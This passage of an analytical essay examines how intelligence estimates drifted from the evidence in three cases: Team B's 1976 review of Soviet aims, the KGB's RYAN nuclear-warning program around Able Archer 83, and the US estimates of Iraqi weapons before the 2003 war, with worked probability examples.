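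The question was also one-sided. Team B was asked to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the estimates indicated, and if so, to explain where the estimates had gone wrong. Nobody commissioned a panel to consider the case that Soviet aims were less threatening. Able people can make a good case for many propositions, including contradictory ones, so a "yes" is little evidence of which account is more likely to be true.

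Before starting, Pipes asked officials whether they wanted judges or advocates. They told him to make as strong a case as he could if he disagreed with the estimate. According to minutes in CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), the members agreed on 18 August that they would produce a "lawyer's brief". They also agreed, five days before their library of documents would be complete, that the existing estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, such as the belief that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive.

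Pipes later cited the team's work schedule to rebut the charge that it had reached its conclusions before seeing the evidence. The minutes suggest that the team began with a fairly firm idea of what was wrong with the estimates. That doesn't prove the charge, because some members already knew the estimates well from earlier jobs.

The organisers changed the reviewers and the question at the same time, so it is impossible to say which mattered more. The evidence also differed somewhat. Team B gave more weight to Soviet military writings and heard its own briefers, among them Sherman Kent and the Air Force's hawkish intelligence chief, George Keegan. But the two groups' disagreements over particular weapons were mostly about how to interpret facts that both accepted.

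### A weapon nobody had seen

The United States kept part of its nuclear force in submarines because the Soviets could not find them in the open ocean. In their 1975 estimate, the agencies judged that the Soviets had little potential for finding the submarines within ten years. The agencies had seen no working system, though they knew that Soviet scientists were doing a great deal of research, much of it on methods that did not rely on sound, such as detecting the magnetic disturbance a submarine causes.

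Team B started from the same facts. It argued that the Soviets gave the problem very high priority, had worked on it for years and had spent heavily. Given all this, it wrote, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It said this could mean that the Soviets had already deployed such systems and would deploy more in the next few years.

This inference runs in the wrong direction. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a working system exists, and that she would have an even chance of spotting one. If she looks and finds nothing, she should lower her figure to about 11 percent. If the Soviets could hide a system perfectly, finding nothing would tell her nothing, and she should stay at 20. Heavy spending might be a reason to start with a higher figure, but failing to see the system is no reason to raise it. (American analysts treated missing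 evidence in a similar way when they assessed Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war.)

A simpler explanation for the missing system was that the research hadn't succeeded. According to Garthoff, the threat Team B feared never arose. The agencies' ten-year forecast was right, although Team B reasonably objected to their confidence in it, since they admitted they understood the research poorly.

Some members noticed the same problem on 8 September, when they discussed whether the Soviets might fire missiles on unusually low flight paths, which would shorten American warning time. According to the CIA minutes, Wolfowitz said that concealing important capabilities was part of the Soviet philosophy. Welch replied that the Soviets had little to gain from concealment in this case, and Graham thought American intelligence could reasonably expect to detect the tests. The final report contains no paper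 on the subject.

### Another forecast of 500 bombers

The Backfire was a new Soviet bomber that the CIA thought was meant mainly for targets in Europe and China. Analysts disagreed about how far it could fly and return without refuelling. Most agencies said about 2,800 miles, while a new CIA study estimated 1,850 to 2,100 nautical miles. Team B thought the dispute mattered little in practice, because every Backfire observed was equipped to refuel in the air. It also noted that the United States planned to send its own FB-111, which had a shorter range, against Soviet targets.

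Team B admitted that the Soviets had few tanker aircraft, practised refuelling very little and flew the Backfire on fairly short missions, all of which was evidence against its view. It set this evidence aside partly by appealing to American practice, even though its main charge against the estimates was "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders think as Americans would in their place.

The Soviets then had just over 20 Backfires at two operational bases. Team B forecast "perhaps 500" by early 1984, and pointed to photographs of a growing factory as a sign that production might go higher still. It then argued that so many Backfires, together with a smaller attack aircraft called the Fencer, would be more than the Soviets needed for Europe and China. This is an example of layering, because within a few paragraphs Team B used its own forecast of how many bombers the Soviets would build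 as evidence of what the bombers were for.

The Soviets had 235 Backfire bombers by 1984, less than half the 500 forecast. Garthoff notes that they trained with the bombers and deployed them for regional missions.

### The missile accuracy panel

The agencies' later estimates came close to the conclusions of the separate panel on missile accuracy, so this looks at first like the best example of reviewers changing an estimate. Accuracy mattered because the United States kept its Minuteman ICBMs in hardened underground silos. Against such a target, halving a warhead's typical miss distance is about as effective as making it eight times more powerful. If Soviet missiles were accurate enough, a surprise attack might destroy most of the Minuteman force.

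Roland Herbst, a member of the panel, described its thinking at a joint meeting on 9 September 1976. According to the CIA minutes, he said that analysts couldn't judge a missile's accuracy from its design alone, because accuracy depended on the quality of the guidance system. No data existed on guidance quality in the SS-18 and SS-19, the two missiles that later caused the most worry. His group still believed that Soviet instruments were better than the agencies had estimated.

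From 1977 to 1980 the agencies also credited these missiles with high accuracy, and by 1978 they expected the Minuteman force to be vulnerable by 1980–81. Politicians began to speak of a "window of vulnerability". Garthoff says the agencies were responding to better-than-expected flight tests in late 1977 and early 1978, and that Team B's arguments had no influence. The analysts discovered only in 1983 that the new accuracy figures were too high, and they revised them in their next estimate, issued early in 1984. An estimate soon afterwards moved the expected date of Minuteman's vulnerability to the early 1990s.

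If Garthoff is right, the analysts mainly misread new evidence, and the reviewers had simply guessed the same wrong answer earlier. Analysts who had recently heard experts call their figures too low may have been more willing to believe an impressive test, and that influence is hard to rule out. But the tests are the better explanation because they account for the timing.

### What the Senate committee found

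The Senate committee accepted that outside experts should review estimates. It found the two technical panels constructive, with a real exchange of views between them and the agencies' analysts. It was harshest about Pipes's panel, finding that the organisers had composed it so that "the outcome of the exercise was predetermined" and that it represented only one segment of opinion. The panel had also spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, when the ground rules called for alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate.

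The committee also blamed the agencies for supervising Pipes's panel loosely and for sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous and articulate opponents. Pipes later wrote, with some relish, that one young analyst at the confrontation on 5 November sat with his mouth open, unable to answer a question. Such a debate was a poor way to find out what the Soviets intended, because a nervous analyst can still be right. Press leaks did further damage, and the committee could not establish who was responsible for them.

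The senators disagreed. Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought that anyone trying to explain past errors would naturally choose people who had disagreed with the estimators. He suggested that a similar exercise in 1962 might have recruited analysts who had doubted the missile gap. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had refused to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union, although an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy.

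Wallop had a point, but later evidence complicates both sides' arguments. By the committee's account, the accuracy panel followed the better process, yet it still overestimated Soviet missiles. "Predetermined" is also slightly too strong for Pipes's panel, whose members argued heatedly over the final part of the report and nearly issued majority and minority versions. The choice of reviewers made a more alarming conclusion very likely, but it did not determine the bomber forecast or the submarine argument.

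### Pipes's defence

Pipes complained that the committee's staff had chosen Harold Ford to draft the report, and that Ford, a recently retired CIA officer, could hardly judge his old colleagues impartially. In effect, he was accusing the committee of choosing a reviewer who would reach the desired verdict, as it had accused the CIA of doing. He also said that senators and journalists had asked about Team B's motives but never about whether it was right.

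Pipes's substantive defence was that more satellite photographs could not fix what had gone wrong in the estimates. In his view, American scientists had concluded that nuclear weapons were useful only for deterrence, and the CIA had adopted this belief and attributed it to Soviet generals. Those generals wrote openly in their journals about winning a nuclear war. He argued that analysts who count missiles always have some idea of what the missiles are for, and that it is better to examine that idea than to borrow it unconsciously from their own country.

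The intelligence agencies' own staff partly agreed with Team B. In a draft review, CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), they complained that Team B's alternative was "asserted, not documented". But after reading the estimates back to 1960, they upheld the charge of mirror-imaging. The agencies had expected the Soviets to settle for rough parity and paid too little attention to Soviet writings that pointed to a desire for more. The reviewers rejected the charge on some subjects, including anti-submarine warfare, where they found the agencies had reached their conclusions through analysis.

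So the diagnosis was at least partly right, but the theory Team B put in place of the old assumption was flawed. It held that the Soviets watched the "correlation of forces", their term for the overall balance of military, economic and political strength between the two sides, and acted cautiously only while it was unfavourable. On this theory Soviet restraint was a sign of weakness, and aggression would follow once the balance improved. Team B also treated Soviet interest in arms control as a way of competing with the United States. It is hard to think of anything the Soviets could have done in 1976 that would have counted against the theory. Ten years later Pipes conceded that Soviet boasts about winning a nuclear war had become quieter, and gave much of the credit to the publicity about Team B.

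Team B treated the economic evidence in the same way. The CIA's new spending estimate meant that the same forces were costing the Soviet economy much more than analysts had thought, with no change in the number of missiles that satellites had counted. The higher cost might have been a sign of strain, but Team B took it as proof that Soviet leaders gave the military priority, and did not expect the civilian economy to constrain them in the foreseeable future. Garthoff writes that Soviet leaders had in fact just slowed the growth of military spending and would not speed it up again for nine years. The CIA was also slow to notice, and until 1982 it estimated growth since 1976 at 4 to 5 percent a year, when the true average was about 2 percent.

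### How far the estimates moved

The agencies issued NIE 11-3/8-76 on 21 December 1976, while Team B was holding its last meeting. They wrote that the Soviets were striving for capabilities that would leave them better off than the United States if war occurred, and that Soviet leaders hoped their nuclear strength would give them "more latitude" abroad. This was close to what the military services had argued in a dissent two years earlier. The services now went further and described the missile buildup as part of a programmed effort to gain a dominant position in the world. The State Department's analysts dissented in the other direction and doubted that Soviet leaders saw winning a war as a practical aim.

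Pipes believed that Team B had caused the change. He wrote that the draft he saw in October differed little from earlier estimates, but that on 2 December he listened "with mounting disbelief" as the official team presented a view that matched his own in all essentials. The official team was led by Howard Stoertz, who had written the 1968 review of the missile gap. In a letter published with a reply from Pipes, Stoertz denied that there had been any drastic reversal. He said the estimates had been growing more pessimistic for several years, mainly because the Soviets kept improving their forces despite détente and arms control agreements. He conceded that some of the 1976 adjustments were made in response to valid points from the three panels.

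Both men had reputations at stake, but the earlier estimates support Stoertz's account. In 1974 and again in 1975, before Team B existed, the agencies had raised the possibility that the Soviets wanted superiority. Even Team B acknowledged that the estimates had become "more realistic" over the previous two years. The Senate committee rejected a newspaper report that the exercise had turned the estimate around "180 degrees". Garthoff also considers the direct effect small, though he thinks Team B encouraged the Air Force's analysts and made some CIA statements more equivocal. Team B probably sharpened some of the wording about Soviet aims in an estimate that was already becoming more pessimistic.

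Its effect on public debate was larger. The *New York Times* put the story on its front page on 26 December, and the Committee on the Present Danger, a lobby Nitze had helped found, campaigned on similar views. In 1978 Moynihan wrote that the notion of a Soviet drive for superiority had gone "from heresy to respectability". The CIA's own view was less settled. Its text in the March 1980 estimate again described approximate parity and mutual deterrence, and the military agencies dissented. That December, the two sides could not agree on key judgments, so that month's estimate carried two sets.

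## How the Soviet RYAN program asked for alarm and then measured it

While American analysts argued over whether the Soviet Union meant to win a nuclear war, Soviet intelligence officers began looking for signs that the United States was about to start one. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, told its senior officers that their main objective was not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington research group, published the text of his speech from the KGB's Ukrainian archives. The warning program was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", though some officials wrote VRYAN, adding a letter for "surprise".

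Soviet leaders had some reason to worry. Many of them had lived through the German surprise attack of June 1941. The United States was about to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Andropov believed these could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes. American warplanes had been flying towards Soviet airspace and turning back at the last moment. In the spring of 1983, US Navy aircraft practised a bombing run over a Soviet military site on a Pacific island.

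Some of the new evidence really was alarming, so rising Soviet alarm was not in itself drift. But the KGB also told its officers to report alarming information even if they did not believe it, and it used a computer model that reduced the balance of power to a single number. Either practice could push an estimate further than the evidence justified.

### How a blood drive became a warning

The fullest Western account of the program is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government kept secret until 2015. The board had earlier pressed for Team B, and its report criticised American estimates from 1984 that had dismissed Soviet fears as propaganda. According to the report, Andropov gave a KGB institute until November 1981 to decide what officers abroad should look for, though the institute protested that it needed longer.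 Some officers in the field thought the instructions were badly conceived because they had been rushed.

In February 1983, KGB headquarters sent its stations in NATO countries a new list of seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers had to find out where government leaders would go in a war and how much blood the blood banks held. They had to watch the heads of churches and banks, and the places where officials would make nuclear decisions. They had to report at least once every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new.

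*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, quotes Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. He said officers were "required to report alarming information" even if they were sceptical of it. Normally an officer who doubts a story leaves it out or explains the doubt. According to the Board, none of the political officers working on RYAN in London believed that an attack was near, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. Their reports to Moscow showed little of this doubt.

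In one example of this feedback loop, the London station reported a local campaign for blood donors because Moscow had asked for evidence of blood drives. KGB officers did not usually name their sources in such cables or add much context. In March 1984 headquarters praised the station's work and called the blood donor report especially interesting, so everyone at the station learned what kind of report Moscow liked.

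That same month the station chief had an officer send a report, taken from a British newspaper, about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base west of London. It went to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format London had not used for more than three years. A junior officer then sent another urgent message after hearing a BBC report on cruise missiles. Readers in Moscow would have seen several warnings arrive from London in quick succession, and could easily have missed that they came from the ordinary news. Headquarters responded by asking for more, and its instructions that year covered banks, post offices and slaughterhouses.

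A blood drive is very weak evidence of war because peaceful countries hold them all the time. Suppose an analyst in Moscow starts by putting the chance of a coming attack at 1 in 1,000, and that stories about blood donors appear in 90 percent of ordinary months and 99 percent of months before an attack. One story should raise her estimate to 1.1 in 1,000, and three independent reports of the same strength should raise it to about 1.3 in 1,000. But if she treats each report as ten times more likely before an attack than in an ordinary month, because it matches an item on an official list of warning signs, three reports will raise her estimate to about 50 percent.

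Similarly, lights on in a ministry at midnight could mean that the staff were preparing for war or finishing a budget. To tell the difference, headquarters needed to know how often each sign appeared in peacetime. The fortnightly reports could have helped, since officers had to send one even when nothing had happened. But officers in London often failed to send them, and headquarters had to remind them.

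It is less certain how far up these reports travelled. According to *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), Yuri Shvets, a former KGB officer in Washington, wrote that information from RYAN went into daily briefing books for the Politburo, the small committee that ran the Soviet Union. If he was right, a story from a local newspaper could have reached the country's leaders without any indication of its source. The KGB had instructed its officers to disregard their doubts, unlike in the invented example of the railway clerk, whose report lost its hedges because people were busy.

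### A catalogue of 292 signs

By October 1983 the KGB had filled seven binders with possible indicators, meaning observable events it took as signs of preparation for an attack. It later turned the indicators into a catalogue, which survives in the files of the Stasi, the East German security service. The final version listed 292 indicators under five headings: politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy.

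Some of the indicators were sensible, such as unusual maintenance of nuclear missiles or large troop movements. Others concerned the habits of people in Washington. *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles's 2020 study based on archives from across the Soviet bloc, lists unusually full car parks, the arrival of several former presidents, and officials all abruptly leaving a dinner or a ball. The KGB also planned to watch for museums closing to evacuate their collections, money moving to banks in neutral countries, and the mass slaughter of livestock.

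Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer and one of the three contributors to *Forecasting Nuclear War*, thinks that some of these entries describe how the Soviet bloc itself would have prepared for war. Team B had accused American analysts of the same kind of mirror-imaging. Fischer explains that the list was so long and indirect because neither the KGB nor the Stasi had an agent who could report an American decision to launch missiles, which left them to count things that anyone could see. Nate Jones, another contributor, thinks the full catalogue makes the program look more rational than earlier extracts did. He notes that RYAN's watchers had identified the two aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war.

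Even a list of sensible indicators will give false alarms if it is long enough. In 1986 the Stasi reported that it was covering 226 of the 292 indicators, to varying degrees. Suppose each of those 226 had a 1 percent chance of appearing in an ordinary month for some innocent reason, independently of the others. Officers would see about two in an average month, and none in only about one month in ten. An analyst would need to know which combinations mattered and how many indicators together should count as a warning. Schaefer and colleagues found no sign that either service had ranked or weighted the indicators, or set a threshold for a warning. The Stasi's figure of 77 percent coverage measured how much its officers were watching, not whether they had seen anything worrying.

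Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, noticed the problem. After talks with the KGB in August 1984, he wrote that analysts must constantly assess whether developments "actually constitute a crisis or not". In his memoirs he called RYAN a burdensome waste of time, but his service still built an early-warning system to match the Soviet one.

### A score for the balance of power

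The Board also described a computer model that the KGB developed in the mid-1970s and put into use in 1979. The model measured the correlation of forces, the balance that Team B believed Soviet leaders watched. The KGB had told the Politburo that it could no longer assess this balance without a computer, because technology and relations with the United States had become too complicated.

The model used about 40,000 weighted elements. The Board did not know what the elements were, but had heard that the KGB chose military, political and economic factors it thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves. The model set American power at 100 and scored the Soviet Union on the same scale. The Politburo reportedly received the results once a month.

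| Soviet score (United States = 100) | What it meant, according to the Board |
|---|---|
| 70 | a desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | the reading by 1984 |
| 40 | critical: below this, the KGB and the military would tell the leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

A score built from 40,000 elements depends heavily on the weights, so it may be less precise than it sounds. Suppose the Soviet Union scores 40 on its economy and 80 on its military strength. If the two count equally, the average is 60, which is safe. If the economy counts seven times as much, the weighted average is 45, which is close to critical, although nothing in the world has changed. Adding more elements can average out random errors in the data, but it doesn't correct the programmers' mistakes in choosing weights.

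A leader also could not tell from the score alone why it had changed. A Soviet score of 60 would fall to 45 if American power grew by a third while Soviet power stayed the same, or if Soviet power shrank by a quarter while American power stayed the same. A leader would want to respond very differently to these two situations.

The choice of factors is harder to defend. Factories and manpower mattered enormously in a war that lasted for years, but in a nuclear war the attacker's main concern is how many of the victim's weapons will survive to hit back. The Board reported American simulations suggesting that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their war aims. That shortfall would have looked terrible in Moscow, but an American president would still have had to expect about 1,500 warheads in retaliation.

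Above all, the model did not measure whether the United States intended to attack. The KGB's analysts assumed that the Americans might be inclined to attack if they ever gained decisive superiority, and the model's thresholds expressed that assumption as a number. The United States had been well ahead in missiles in 1961 and had not attacked, which was some evidence against the assumption. In 1957, American estimators had similarly inferred what the Soviets would build from what they could build.

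According to Fischer's 1997 study, the KGB concluded from a computer-based forecast in early 1981 that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. That was correct, which is a reason not to dismiss the modelling altogether. The doubtful step was inferring that the country was therefore about to be attacked.

Almost all the top Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, and the Board suspected that this made them more willing to trust a model that seemed scientific. The guess is reasonable, because engineers work with thresholds and safety margins every day, and a score of 60 with a preferred margin of 70 would have looked familiar. But engineers get those figures from physical tests, such as loading beams until they break, and nobody had ever observed whether a rival would attack a country whose score fell below 40. Some officials were more sceptical. In 1985 Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist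 Party official, pointed out that American computers had often mistaken geese for Soviet missiles, and he thought people should be just as wary of Soviet systems.

The Board said that the model's influence on the Politburo was "not clear", and it found no military plans tied to the score. Its report includes the claim that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. Censors removed the words that introduce this claim, so readers cannot tell who made it or how much the Board believed it.

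### Able Archer 83

The argument over RYAN mostly concerns Able Archer 83, an exercise held from 7 to 11 November 1983 in which NATO staff rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In the script, a war in Europe escalated from conventional fighting to chemical weapons and then to nuclear strikes. The exercise came at the end of Autumn Forge, a much larger series. East-West relations were already very bad. Two months earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and the first Pershing II missiles were due within weeks.

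The Board thought Soviet commanders may have suspected the exercise was cover for a real attack. It listed unusual military activity in response, including helicopters moving nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Soviet air units suspended all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, many more than in earlier years. On 8 or 9 November, KGB headquarters also told its stations in Western Europe to report on the alert status of American bases. The Board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, but found it hard to gauge how worried they were. American intelligence had seen no large-scale preparations for war.

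Jones, who worked at the National Security Archive, went further and argued that the Soviets had mistaken the exercise for the prelude to a real attack. The Archive's 2018 collection uses Soviet sources to support the claim that the fear was real, though it acknowledges there is no evidence that a launch was imminent. On 19 November 1983 Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, wrote in the newspaper *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment for war. He may have been writing for effect. A confidential article in the Soviet General Staff's journal repeated his warning three months later, which is better evidence, although its author attributed part of the point to Western observers.

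Miles rejects the idea that Soviet leaders expected an attack. He found that East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance. They wrote that its escalation to nuclear war served the exercise's purposes and did not reflect NATO's view of the world. Rainer Rupp, a Stasi agent at NATO headquarters, saw no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. The Politburo discussed domestic business at its first meeting after the exercise, though it had held an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a Politburo member, later said the matter had never reached him.

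Miles also argues that RYAN could not have set off a crisis because it was still a research project. A month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, head of the KGB's foreign intelligence arm, told Wolf that the central decisions about RYAN had not yet been made. This is strong evidence that nobody had finished the system for analysing the indicators. But in the same round of talks, Kryuchkov said that some officers abroad were already reporting on their assignments every two weeks. The KGB was collecting alarming reports before it had worked out how to weigh them. RYAN was therefore unlikely to trigger a nuclear strike, but it could still have made its readers more anxious.

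Some of the other evidence is less decisive than either side suggests. Several Soviet officials said after the Cold War that they had never heard of Able Archer, but the National Security Archive (2013) pointed out that Soviet officers knew the whole series of exercises as Autumn Forge. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a former chief of the General Staff, did not remember Able Archer but named Autumn Forge among NATO's most dangerous exercises. The Politburo's silence is hard to interpret because Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was seriously ill and governed from his hospital bed. His bodyguards told an interviewer that there had been no emergency visits during the exercise.

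Miles says the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the script moved to nuclear use. This is one of his best arguments, because commanders who feared a real strike would hardly have relaxed at that moment. The Board says only that the alert had evidently ended by 11 November, and it has flights suspended until the 10th. If the Board's dates are right, Miles's argument is much weaker.

Both sides quote the same remark by Andropov, who told the head of the Stasi in July 1981 that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war". He thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to win without fighting. Miles uses the remark to show that Andropov understood American restraint. The National Security Archive also prints Andropov's next sentence, "Maybe I am wrong."

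Miles is more convincing about the exercise itself. Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces at the time, said that his and other nuclear units had gone on combat alert, but that they knew NATO was holding an exercise and could not fully rule out a strike. The alert therefore looks like a precaution against an unlikely attack rather than a sign that they expected one. The Soviet response to a false alarm six weeks earlier also supports Miles. On 26 September, when a satellite system reported American missiles on their way, the duty officer dismissed the warning and the General Staff accepted his judgement at once. Torigian (2021), who reviewed Miles's article favourably, suggested that we may learn more about the stability of the nuclear balance from this incident than from Able Archer.

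### How far to trust the sources

Much of what the West first learned about RYAN came from Gordievsky. He worked in the London station and is a good witness to what happened there, and later documents support a good deal of his account. Andropov's speeches confirm that the KGB had orders to watch for a nuclear strike, and Kryuchkov's remark about reports every two weeks matches the instructions Gordievsky published. A Czechoslovak intelligence officer who worked with the KGB on RYAN partly corroborated his account.

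Gordievsky is a weaker witness to what people believed in Moscow. He did not sit in the General Staff or the Politburo, and Akhromeyev accused him of inventing stories to improve his standing in the West. Akhromeyev had his own reputation to protect, but nobody has found the telegram that Gordievsky said reported an alert at American bases during the exercise. The Board conducted at least 75 interviews, but only with American and British officials, so they do not fill this gap in the Soviet evidence. Torigian concludes more broadly that even a high-level American assessment can be wrong about what foreign leaders were thinking.

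One advantage of the Stasi files is that officials wrote them at the time, for their own use. But most of the newer ones date from 1984 or later, and no RYAN report from November 1983 has surfaced. East Germany did not begin systematic collection until 1985, but that is weak evidence of when the KGB began. The KGB may also have told its allies less than it knew.

The computer model is the least well documented part of this account. The Board repeatedly wrote "reportedly" when describing it, and censors have redacted the sources, so the figures of 60, 45 and 40 could all come from one person. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the Stasi files, in which officials were still struggling in the mid-1980s to make computers useful for RYAN. There may have been two systems, a working model of the overall balance and an unfinished one for processing indicators. Gordievsky also described a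 large model of the correlation of forces, but he placed it in the Ministry of Defence, while the Board placed it in the KGB.

Moscow asked for signs of an attack, officers who doubted there would be one sent them anyway, and headquarters praised the officers for it. This collection loop could have operated even if no Soviet leader was alarmed by Able Archer. It is much less clear how far the reports changed Soviet leaders' minds, since the leaders had been worried before the program began and had other reasons to stay worried.

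### Monthly reports until 1989

By mid-1984 KGB officers in London sensed that Moscow's requests were becoming a ritual. When the acting station chief visited headquarters in January 1985 and tried to discuss RYAN, a senior friend replied with a swear word. Yet the KGB had expanded the program in July 1984, creating a new division and setting aside 300 posts, although it had trouble finding qualified people to fill them.

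Monthly reports survive from August 1986 to April 1989, when Soviet and American leaders were negotiating and signing disarmament agreements. In September 1987 officers reported on plans to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles, under a title that still referred to indicators of a sudden nuclear attack. The officers also covered that year's Able Archer exercise and noted calmly that NATO had "simulated" the change from peace to war.

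The KGB did not close the program until late 1991, about a month before the Soviet Union collapsed. Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, said RYAN had amounted to regular reports that one country or another did not intend to drop nuclear bombs on the USSR in the next few days.

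## How an assumption about Iraqi weapons became a finding

In October 2002, five months before the US-led invasion of Iraq, the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraqi weapons. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. None of this was true. The agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraqi weapons, according to the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005). President Bush had appointed the commission under Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator. The report's chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, traces how the judgements changed over a decade.

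Many of the KGB officers who collected for RYAN doubted what they sent to Moscow, but the American analysts believed what they wrote about Iraq. They began by reasonably guessing that a government that had hidden weapons before was probably hiding them again. Over about ten years, they came to treat that guess as fact.

### The surprise of 1991

In November 1990 the agencies had detected no coordinated Iraqi nuclear weapons program, so they judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a bomb until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been pursuing several ways of enriching uranium and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected. They had also thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents. After Hussein Kamil, who ran Iraq's weapons programs, defected in 1995, Iraq admitted it had made more than 30,000 litres.

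Analysts correctly concluded from these errors that Iraq could hide large programs from them. But inspectors would find nothing whether Iraq had hidden its weapons well or destroyed them. Iraq also obstructed the inspectors, which made hiding seem much more likely.

The commission blamed analysts for demanding proof that Iraq had no weapons, not for starting from the hypothesis that it had them. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only a very well-placed and reliable source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its program. Several human sources said before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons, and one said that Iraq would never admit this because weakness was suicidal in the Middle East. Intelligence officers dismissed such reports as disinformation. In 12 years, the agencies produced no papers on whether Saddam Hussein might have destroyed his stockpiles.

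When UN inspectors could not find Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories, the CIA told a senior policymaker that years of fruitless searches "indicate they are well hidden". Team B had drawn much the same conclusion when it found no Soviet system for detecting submarines.

### From "could" to "has"

The table follows the main judgements as the commission reported them.

| Weapons | Date | What the agencies judged | What was new |
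|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 1994 | Iraq is determined to rebuild its program but has not begun | discoveries after the 1991 war |
| | 1997 | "no firm evidence" of rebuilding, though it may have begun | nothing specific; six years had passed |
| | December 2000 | no major steps towards rebuilding | inspectors had left in 1998 |
| | October 2002 | Iraq is rebuilding (moderate confidence) | attempts to buy aluminium tubes and other equipment |
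| Biological | 1997 | Iraq is hiding parts of its program but will probably wait before producing again | Iraq's admissions about its work before 1991 |
| | 1999 | Iraq is "revitalizing" the program and probably still working to produce agents | inspectors had left; no reliable reports of production |
| | December 2000 | one source suggests production, which the agencies cannot confirm | first reports from "Curveball" |
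| | October 2002 | Iraq "has" biological weapons (high confidence) | more from Curveball, and one report each from three others |
| Chemical | 1995 | Iraq could start production within weeks of a decision | gaps in Iraq's accounts of its old stocks |
| | early 2002 | 10–100 tons in stock, no evidence of large-scale production | 1998 discoveries about Iraq's weapons before 1991 |
| | October 2002 | Iraq has restarted production and probably has 100–500 tons | satellite photographs of trucks at ammunition depots |

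The agencies were closest to the truth in the late 1990s, when they kept writing that they had no firm evidence. Each large change in wording in 2002 followed new information, but that information was much too weak to support the change, and the old assumption made it look stronger than it was.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for weapons. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and had probably destroyed the last of its biological agents by 1992. The only chemical munitions it found dated from before the 1991 war. The agencies had been right that Iraq was building missiles with a longer range than the UN allowed. The group also judged that Saddam Hussein had hoped to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended.

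In late 2002 Saddam told his senior officers that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. This surprised them, and some still expected him to bring out chemical weapons once the invasion began. It would be unfair to expect American analysts to have known what Iraqi generals didn't, but the analysts knew how little evidence they had and could have said so.

### How doubt disappeared between layers

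The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) criticised analysts for layering, or building on earlier judgements as though they were certain. The estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons is the clearest example.

From March 2002, satellite photographs showed tanker trucks visiting Iraqi ammunition depots. Iraq had used trucks of this type to move chemical weapons in the 1980s, so analysts judged that it was probably doing so again. Because there were many shipments, they judged that Iraq had already distributed chemical weapons to its forces. From this they inferred that Iraq had added to its stockpile in the past year, and therefore that it had restarted production. All these judgments depended on what was in the trucks, which could equally have been there to supply water or fight fires. After the war, imagery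 analysts re-examined one of the most suspicious sites and concluded that the activity there had been ordinary maintenance and supply work.

Suppose an analyst is 75 percent sure that the trucks are carrying chemical weapons. If they are, she is 75 percent sure that the weapons have reached the army, and if they have, 75 percent sure that Iraq made them recently. The chance that all three are true is about 42 percent. On the scale US analysts now use, each step is "likely" but the conclusion is "unlikely". Other evidence could raise the figure, but an analyst who treats each step as settled before taking the next won't notice that the probability falls with each one.

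The apparent increase in truck traffic may also have been partly due to more frequent photography. American satellites began taking many more pictures of suspected weapons sites and depots in March 2002, when analysts thought the new activity began. Most didn't know how much the coverage had grown. Analysts couldn't tell whether the truck traffic was new at depots that satellites had rarely photographed before.

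The estimate of the stockpile's size developed in a similar way. In 1999 analysts had estimated 10 to 100 tons, largely because of gaps in Iraq's accounts of what it had made and used. They used that estimate to set the bottom of the new range at 100 tons, the top of the old one. They based the new upper limit of 500 tons partly on how much Iraq had owned before the Gulf War.

Analysts also treated evidence of one weapons program as support for the existence of another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical program. Then they saw the reports of mobile biological laboratories and reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. Those reports came mainly from Curveball, so the chemical assessment lost part of its support when his story was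 discredited.

### The aluminium tubes

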